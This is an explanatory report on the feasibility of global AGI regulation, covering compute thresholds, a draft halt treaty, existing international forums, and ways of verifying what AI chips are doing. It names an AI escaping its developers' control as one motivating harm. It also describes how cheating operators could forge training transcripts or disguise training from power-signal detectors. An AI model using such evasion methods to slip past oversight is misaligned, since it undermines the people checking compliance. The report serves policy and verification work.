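# Is global regulation of AGI feasible, and could public alarm bring it about?

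## What would a global regime for AGI have to do?

Global regulation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, would require the world's governments to share rules on who may develop it and under what conditions. No such rules exist. In international relations, a "regime" is the set of rules, institutions and means of checking compliance that states use to govern a matter jointly. Supporters of a regime for AGI believe that AGI, or the stronger systems that might follow it, could cause a catastrophe that no country could prevent on its own. Some opponents doubt the danger, some doubt that rival powers could ever check on one another, and others fear the institution that would do the checking.

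### Terms and measures

Definitions of AGI differ, and a treaty would have to work despite that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe AGI as systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that argues for a halt to the most advanced AI development. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define it more strictly, as a system that can pursue complex goals by itself over long periods and is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. A system could meet the first definition but fall well short of the second. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

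Proposals for controlling AGI tend to rely on something countable, because inspectors cannot measure general intelligence directly and a company accused of building AGI could always dispute the term. They usually choose compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. The size of a training run is expressed in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Eight billion people, each doing one operation per second without stopping, would need about 16 million years to do that many.

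A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a regime monitors, licenses or forbids a training run or a computer cluster. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek-R1 needed. Compute is only a proxy for danger. Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in a few years will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount today, and a fixed threshold would gradually become a worse measure of danger. Regulators also refer to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This definition stays current as the technology improves, but it gives inspectors nothing fixed to measure.

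AI hardware can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing power. The American company Nvidia sells the H100 for AI work. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored buildings, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so 16 of them running at half that speed would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Frontier developers get there faster by using thousands of these expensive, specialised chips at once, and a government might hope to find that many.

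### Why one country's rule may not be enough

National law can deal with much of the harm that AI does. A state can punish discrimination by an automated hiring system, or keep an unsafe product off its own market, whatever its neighbours decide. The argument for a global regime rests on harms that can reach a country almost regardless of where the AI was developed, such as an attack on computer networks, a biological weapon designed with a model's help, or a system that escapes its developers' control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add preventive war, since a government that expects its rival to gain total dominance through AGI has a motive to strike first. A country that banned AGI at home would still be exposed to all of these. Even the European Union's AI Act, which covers foreign firms that bring their systems to Europe, would not limit what a foreign laboratory could train if it sold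 nothing there.

The size of the danger is disputed, and so is the need for anything as drastic as a worldwide limit. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. That share is high for a profession judging the possible results of its own work, though most respondents put the chance lower.

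A country that pauses alone can also be overtaken. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, without enforcement elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for somebody else to reach the same point. These are rough guesses from 2025, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how far the frontier then was from superintelligence. But a country pausing alone could still be overtaken if the estimates are off by some months.

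Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how governments conclude that they should race to AGI. The reasoning is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two powers each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

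An agreement can remove the incentive to cheat if inspectors catch violations before the cheater has won. Suppose they detect a violation with probability *p*, early enough for the other side to start racing too. The cheater then expects 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p*, against 3 for keeping the deal, so cheating is the worse choice once *p* exceeds one half. The payoffs are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to trust only their order, so one half should not be taken as a target for real inspectors. But for any payoffs in the same order, keeping the deal becomes the better choice at some probability of detection below 1.

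Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves reject the dilemma as a description of the AGI race. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that the first country to build AGI might not gain the total dominance that makes racing look attractive. They accept that racing could make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but argue that an opponent's choice is uncertain and depends partly on one's own. If they are right, the situation is closer to an assurance game, in which each side is content to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. A regime would then have less need for punishment, but it would still need inspectors, because rivals who distrust each other have few other sources of assurance.

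A regime for AGI would have to set a measurable limit, cover every country able to cross it, detect violations in time, and respond strongly enough to deter cheating. A regime with milder aims, such as common safety tests, could work with less.

### Two kinds of feasibility

A global regime for AGI is technically feasible if someone could find violations and stop them. It is politically feasible if governments would agree to the rules, ratify them (formally make the signed treaty binding, often through a vote in the legislature) and keep to them when it became inconvenient.

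Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect today, but they also say that the political will does not exist. The second claim deserves more trust because they would like it to be false. The first needs outside testing. They acknowledge that governments would give up benefits from better AI, the United States would surrender its lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would bear losses, and the controls themselves could help an authoritarian government. These drawbacks largely explain the lack of political will.

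Whether a global regime is feasible may depend on how soon there is political will for one. Scher and colleagues warn that chips may spread to more places and that the chip supply chain, which a few firms dominate today, may become less concentrated. AI systems may also begin to speed up AI research. Each of these changes would make compliance harder to check. If political will takes ten years to build, the technical means of enforcement may be gone by then.

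One hopeful hypothesis, and the most important one for the rest of this report, is that AI itwill create the political will for regulation, because a visible breakthrough or accident will frighten the public into demanding laws. For that to produce a global regime, people must first notice the event and find it alarming rather than just impressive. They must care enough for politicians to feel pressure. Legislators must then pass laws that affect the development of AGI, and not just whatever was in the news. Finally, national laws must lead to an agreement with rival countries, where the public may have reacted quite differently. A breakthrough is an especially uncertain trigger, because the same demonstration that scares voters can persuade a defence ministry that its country must not come second.

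### Where the idea came from

Before 2022, the argument for controlling AGI appeared mostly in academic books and papers, and few politicians took part in the discussion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence popularised the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace a related worry, that competitors will trade safety for speed, to work by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in 2016 and by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2018.

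The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the subject to a mass audience. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it included no specific policy. By late 2025 tens of thousands of people had signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in".

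Support for racing to build AGI grew in the same years. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first, and the American government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it imperative to win the race. Growing alarm had not so far overcome this rivalry.

### What exists at the end of 2026

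Governments have set up several international forums for AI since 2023, but none can order a company or a state to stop a training run.

The AI governance bodies with the broadest membership belong to the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two by consensus, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all member states. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, with at most two of any nationality. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the Panel, which writes an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts but does not cover military AI. The United Nations says that the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, and that the Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce.

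The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the Panel presented a preliminary report. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, and the next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reported that the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting were unequal access to AI, the capacity of poorer countries, the protection of human rights and of children, and cooperation. Those concerns are reasonable, since most of the countries attending will never train a frontier model, but they do not include limits on AGI. The Panel may still matter indirectly to such limits, because it would give governments that distrust each other's experts at least one assessment in common.

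The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, has gone further legally by producing a treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, requires parties to take measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada but not China, and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month wait, so it cannot take effect before February 2027, about two and a half years after the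 first signatures.

Even if ratified, the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) would not be a regime for AGI. Under Article 3, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes national defence entirely, along with research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The first two exemptions would cover a secret military project to build AGI, and the third would usually cover a company's training run. Parties must assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but they need not impose one, and the duty does not extend to development. Enforcement is also light. Each party sets up or designates its own domestic oversight bodies and reports periodically, disputes are settled by negotiation or other peaceful means of the parties' choice,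 and any party can leave on about three months' notice.

The Swiss government counts three AI summits between 2023 and 2025, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris, and another followed in New Delhi in February 2026. A summit can commit its participants only to what they choose to sign. The Paris meeting failed to reach consensus, according to the Indian government's account in the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* report. In New Delhi, 88 countries and international organisations backed the final declaration, including the United States and China, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). But the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles", and the American delegation warned at the summit against centralised global control. The two rivals'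 support for a declaration that does not bind them is weak evidence that they would sign one that did. The separate talks on AI that they agreed to in September 2026 are bilateral and have yet to produce any limits.

The series continues in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications, in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), gives the meeting two priorities: using AI to drive prosperity, and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

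## What kinds of regime have been proposed?

The summit declarations let every laboratory carry on as before. Researchers and campaigners have drafted regimes that would require much more of states. The strictest would have them give up the most advanced AI until somebody can show that it is safe.

### Five designs

The mildest kind of regime would set common standards for testing models and require states to tell one another about accidents. Governments have shown the most interest in this kind, since it would require little of them. Scher and colleagues want a much stricter regime, but the steps they propose for today are similar. They include a hotline between American and Chinese officials and joint standards for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Such a regime might prevent misunderstandings, but a state determined to build AGI could keep working on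 it without breaking the rules.

Under a licensing regime, a developer would need a regulator's permission for a large training run. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation by Markus Anderljung and colleagues as an example. Licensing lets development continue, which appeals to people who want the benefits of better AI and trust a regulator to recognise a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues do not share that trust, because they argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align an advanced AI (make it reliably act as people intend).

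A cap forbids training runs above a set size, whoever the developer is. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the campaigner Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would ban the development of any AI system above the cap. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), including Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI, describe a similar limit as a "Compute Pause Button". They would build limits into chips, keep a registry of chips and buyers, and back both with export controls and production quotas. They argue that existing rules mostly govern how people use AI, which is too late if training alone can produce something uncontrollable.

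Other proposals would ban AGI or superintelligence by name. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for prohibiting AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, and for building tools that people control instead. He wants the prohibition to be international because developers could evade a local one by moving. Such a ban has to cover more than a compute cap does, because better algorithms could produce superintelligence with less compute. Its drafters must therefore also decide what to do about research.

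The last design is a joint project, in which countries would build advanced AI together. Its supporters want the technology without a race to develop it. Members would have to give up their own frontier programmes, or the race would continue. An international laboratory would also face the same unsolved alignment problem as a company. Scher and colleagues still see a place for a globally monitored project at the end of a halt, so a country could consistently support a ban now and a joint project later.

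### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has 15 articles, each with a commentary. A companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. The treaty's severe terms are easier to understand given that belief.

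Article I would commit each party not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone within its borders from doing so. Proving that a laboratory was trying to build superintelligence would be very hard, so under Article II any unauthorised development beyond the agreement's limits is presumed to be an attempt.

Under Article III, the United States and China would run the agreement as the only initial members of an Executive Council. The Council would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency of inspectors and engineers beneath it. The agency's director could change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has no easy way to sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself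 bound and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material.

Other countries could join the agreement, and the Council could admit new members, but Article XIV would let the Council amend the text without anyone else's vote. Other governments might reasonably question whether to sign. The draft's main inducement is that parties could keep buying AI chips under supervision, while exporters would normally refuse to supply outsiders. Scher and colleagues propose economic sanctions where that is not enough.

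Article IV would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show the agency its code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors present in the building. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit, and developers had released many of them openly, so no government could recall those. The agency could exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

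Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared building, although owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. An appendix sets out a slower timetable, in which authorities would register clusters of 10,000 on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but those of 16 only in the second year. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and any factory they could not track would have to stop making them. Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing, and Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

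Article VIII would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training across scattered computers and on better AI chips. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing work that the agency classed as prohibited. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research.

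A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection under Article X, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so as the text stands, its two founding members, China and the United States, could each block inspections of their own sites. They are the countries most able to cheat, so a veto would prevent inspections where they matter most. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well, so each would still have some information about the other's activities.

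Article XI sets a fast timetable for disputes, giving an accused country five days to explain itself. Under Article XII, punishment would normally begin with trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, a state could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had never signed. It could act on its own judgement, and the Council would review the decision. The other parties would promise in advance not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell out these attacks because they regard the threat as central to deterrence. The promise not to retaliate would be very hard to keep if the data centre belonged to a nuclear power.

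The agency would test newly trained models to see whether the thresholds needed changing (Article XIII). A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice (Article XV), but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain open to attack if it then pursued superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues sketch what they call a hypothetical, slower route for governments that are not ready to sign. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Next, they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and try out inspections on each other only after these steps. The early steps look achievable and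 would be useful even if nothing followed. However, they would not oblige either country to agree to limits, and AI would keep improving while the two sides built trust.

The halt would have no end date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence, controls on misuse are strong, and a cautious, globally monitored project exists to build it. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft includes no method for measuring these conditions. Because the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt by declaring the conditions unmet, and the other would have to accept that or withdraw.

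### Where the thresholds fall

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in four proposals. Its figures for Miotti come from *A Narrow Path*, a plan he and colleagues published in 2025, not from the 2023 treaty.

| Proposal | Oversight of training runs begins (FLOP) | Training ban begins (FLOP) | Rules for clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
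| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ (licence) | 10²⁷ | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ (licence) | 10²⁷ | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ban above 10²⁰ |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, although Koopmanschap and Barten's entry for their proposal lists it as a strict limit.

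The draft by Scher and colleagues would have made three well-known open models illegal. They estimate that training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. All three would have been legal under the 10²⁵ limit of Al Ramiah and colleagues. Miotti and Aguirre would not have required a licence for training runs of that size, though the computers might have needed one. A developer could use 250 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1 before reaching the 10²⁷ bans.

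The Miotti and Aguirre plans limit computing speed so that large training runs take longer. Aguirre's largest legal cluster, about 100,000 H100s, would need almost four months at full speed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Miotti's, about 10,000 H100s, would need just over three years. The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft by Scher and colleagues serves the same purpose at a smaller scale. They calculate that a cluster of that size, running at half its top speed, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a fast, low-precision number format. In the more precise format common in training, it would take about four years.

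The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defends its low figure in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers only learn that after training, when it may be too late. No one knows how many FLOP superintelligence would take, either. The "scaling laws" that companies use to plan large runs predict performance on a narrow statistical task, such as guessing the next piece of text, but not which real-world abilities will follow. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore sets the limit below the 2025 frontier and admits that even this is a gamble.

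A low limit is also the hardest to enforce. According to MIRI, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, which many companies could afford, and inspectors would notice 100,000 chips far more easily than 1,000. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Higher limits would be easier to enforce but would allow much more powerful models.

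Any fixed compute limit also weakens over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and it suspects that the recent rate is faster. At a threefold rate, in two years a 10²⁴ run would match one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, more than any of the three open models used. In a little over six years it would match one that takes 10²⁷ today, so the strictest draft's limit would allow models as capable as the loosest draft's limit allows now. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a model reaches a set level of performance with less compute than before. Scher and colleagues would try to stop the algorithms from improving.

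### The dispute over research

That choice leads to the most controversial part of their draft, its restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it here on practical grounds. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a single H100 would do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Inspectors would then have to watch private homes, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

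They think the ban could stay narrow because few people do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the number of people critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. But the ban would also cover publishing and teaching, and about 70,000 people attend the conferences where such work is shared. It could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated much nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question.

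The argument for including research is sound if the aim is to hold AI at its present level for decades. A pause of a few years could probably work without including research, if it started with a low enough threshold.

### Objections to a halt

Some opponents reject even a temporary halt. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". An essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's greatest single risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who quote both and disagree with them, summarise the case against a halt. If AGI could cure diseases, slow ageing and speed up economic growth, then people who might have benefited will lose out with each year of delay. A halt might also fail to improve safety, because alignment researchers need advanced systems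 to study and may need them as assistants.

Scher and colleagues respond to the concern about lost benefits by saying that the public would keep the AI it already has and gain new narrow systems for uses such as medicine. This would preserve some of the benefits, but not those that better general models might have brought, and they accept that loss to avoid a greater one. They are more sceptical of the plan to use AI assistants for alignment research, because an early AGI might not be good enough to solve the problem, and one that was good enough might not be under control. They allow that the plan could work, but call it an irresponsible gamble. Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has yet had such a system to try.

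Critics also fear what governments would do with the powers that a halt requires. Officials would know where every large cluster was, approve training runs and track individual scientists, and one of the two governments in charge would be China's. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might put one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear plants, and that narrow legal powers and multilateral control could limit abuse.

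This reply works only if superintelligence is near and would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would be decisive. If they are right, the halt would prevent a less extreme concentration of power than Scher and colleagues suppose, but the surveillance would still begin immediately.

Other critics accept the danger but prefer a less demanding plan. Some would wait and pause later. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must police all use of it as well as the training of new models. Others would build defences, as societies do against most threats. Scher and colleagues think this would fail against biological weapons, where attack may cost far less than protection, and in the period before defenders had secured their networks. Still others would track only new chips, but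 Scher and colleagues point out that enough chips already exist for a secret project.

Scher and colleagues chose to keep existing chips and rely on inspectors, which can look too mild. By their figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than three hours. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might force a cheat to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but everyone would lose the AI services that run on those chips.

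Whether a milder plan would be enough depends mostly on what it has to prevent. Scher and colleagues assume a chance of extinction of around 10%, with no reliable way to reduce it while development continues. If they are right, licensing and voluntary standards are plainly too weak. Someone who worries mainly about cyberattacks, or who thinks extinction is far less likely, could reject the halt and still want licences and shared safety tests.

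## Could inspectors tell what known AI computers are doing?

A compute limit is of little use unless inspectors can check compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the limits get lower. Known chips and new chips are easier to monitor because inspectors know where to look.

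Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime of overlapping checks for known chips. Every chip sits in a monitored building, where inspectors at first have constant access. Cameras, power and network sensors, and security features in the chips provide evidence, and inspectors repeat some of the declared work to check that it happened as claimed. If doubts remain, they switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough, since cutting the power to a building stops every chip in it.

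They are probably right, as long as the host government lets inspectors reach the switch. But a regime that often had to shut down data centres would lose support quickly. So most research in this field is about how to tell permitted work from forbidden work while the computers keep running.

### Checking a declared training run

Much of this research builds on a scheme proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In the scheme, each chip's firmware (its built-in software) copies the weights in the chip's memory at random moments. It then computes a hash of the copy, a short code that identifies it because finding other data with the same code is practically impossible. The operator keeps the copy, and the hash is stored where inspectors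 can find it. The random timing stops the operator from loading fake weights just before a copy is due.

The operator also keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in the order used, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. Inspectors then pick chips at random. They check each chip's serial number to confirm that the operator still has it, then read its log and look for signs of tampering. A government that did not want foreigners in its data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

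Each hash has to match a transcript. Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors repeat a few short stretches. They start from one saved copy of the model, train it on the listed data and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. An exact match is unlikely because tiny hardware differences add up. If the transcript passes, inspectors know how much compute the run used and what data went into it. An operator who cannot produce a matching transcript has to explain why.

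Forgery is the main weakness. Researchers had fooled early versions of the repetition test by 2023, and Shavit points out that a government would be a stronger opponent than those versions were designed for. It would have the true transcript to work from, and it might spend more on the forgery than on the training. One defence is to make operators submit a hash of their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot know what the random copies will contain. It is unclear how to do this for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because much of the data does not exist beforehand.

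AI chips also run other heavy computing, such as climate models, and the firmware cannot easily distinguish these jobs from AI work. Until someone solves this problem, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging. The logs would then let inspectors check only the chips that the owner had agreed to have monitored.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Suppose 5% of an operator's chips took part in a forbidden run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 95% chance of not having taken part, so the chance that inspectors find at least one that did in *n* checks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 90% with 45 checks and 99% with 90. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that took part and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. If only 1% took part, inspectors making 45 checks would find one just 36% of the time, and they would need 230 checks to reach 90%.

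The calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of the chips and pick from it at random, and that the operator cannot swap chips before they arrive. It also assumes that every guilty chip carries evidence inspectors will recognise. Shavit relaxes the last assumption. If a chip copies its weights once every ten days on average, it has a 5% chance of making no copy in a given month. Only 4.75% of the chips, rather than 5%, would then carry evidence, which raises the number of checks from 45 to 48.

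A low compute limit makes sampling much harder, because a small run needs few chips. A run of *H* FLOP lasting *T* days needs *H*/(*aT*) chips, if each performs *a* FLOP per day. Dividing that by the total number of chips gives the share used for the run. At full speed, about 32 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. If they belonged to an operator with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need roughly 7,600 checks a year for a 90% chance of finding one of them. For a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP, Shavit calculates that 60 checks would be enough. These odds apply only to runs that reach about twice the limit, because copies made before a run passes the limit don't show a violation.

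Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to make about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 of them, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had in 2021. But the world now has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. On Shavit's other assumptions, that many chips would require about 470 inspectors, and enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would require about 4,700. Governments could afford that many, but the agency would be far larger than Shavit had in mind.

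### Evidence from outside the chip

All of this relies on chips to record their own activity honestly, although their owner has unlimited physical access to them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, therefore propose six layers of checks that are largely independent:

- security features built into the chips
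- taps on the network that connects them
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, and a cheat would have to get past all of them.

Baker and colleagues have little confidence in the security of today's chips. Researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' protections, and manufacturers often cannot fix hardware flaws after sale. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Rival states would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chips, which would be hard for China if the designer is American.

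External devices avoid some of these problems. They can be simpler than an AI chip, both sides can examine the design, and engineers can attach them to chips already in use. Power sensors would help inspectors account for what the chips are doing. If the declared work seems unnecessarily slow, or the chips use more power than it needs, they may be doing something else as well. Network taps would sample the data passing between machines and compare it with what the declared work should produce. But the most thorough taps would require companies to redesign the equipment that links their chips, and precise accounting might require a sensor on every chip. Inspectors could also miss a small violation that falls within the margin of error.

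Power measurements for a whole building do not reveal very much about what its computers are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. It cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but that software also used network and processor data. An operator who was cheating would also try to disguise the work. One classifier reached 98% accuracy in normal conditions, but caught only 43% of the training that had been disguised in a particular way.

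Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested giving inspectors brief access to the code so they could confirm that the chips were doing permitted work and record the power signal. Inspectors would then watch only for departures from that record, so they would not have to anticipate every way of disguising prohibited work.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a November 2026 preprint (Kimpson 2026), reported a promising test of this idea. Kimpson clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work, which meant answering prompts or standing idle. The recordings included no training, but the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

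That is an impressive result for a single chip running a very small model, but the operator in Kimpson's test did not study the detector and adapt to it. The method also depends on setting the alarm level with data that contains no training. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the level, the detector missed one disguised run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at one per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to look for many chips raising the alarm together, as might happen in a large training run.

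A cruder method may work sooner. Scher and Thiergart would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large updates, while a chip answering a question only has to send out some text. The slow connections would therefore block large training runs without stopping ordinary use of existing models. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without needing to see any code. However, the limits might also block services that handle images or video, and a new training method that needs less communication could get around them.

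### People on the site

Cameras and resident inspectors cannot see what a chip is calculating, but they can make sure that nobody removes chips, rewires the network or tampers with the sensors, which all the other methods depend on.

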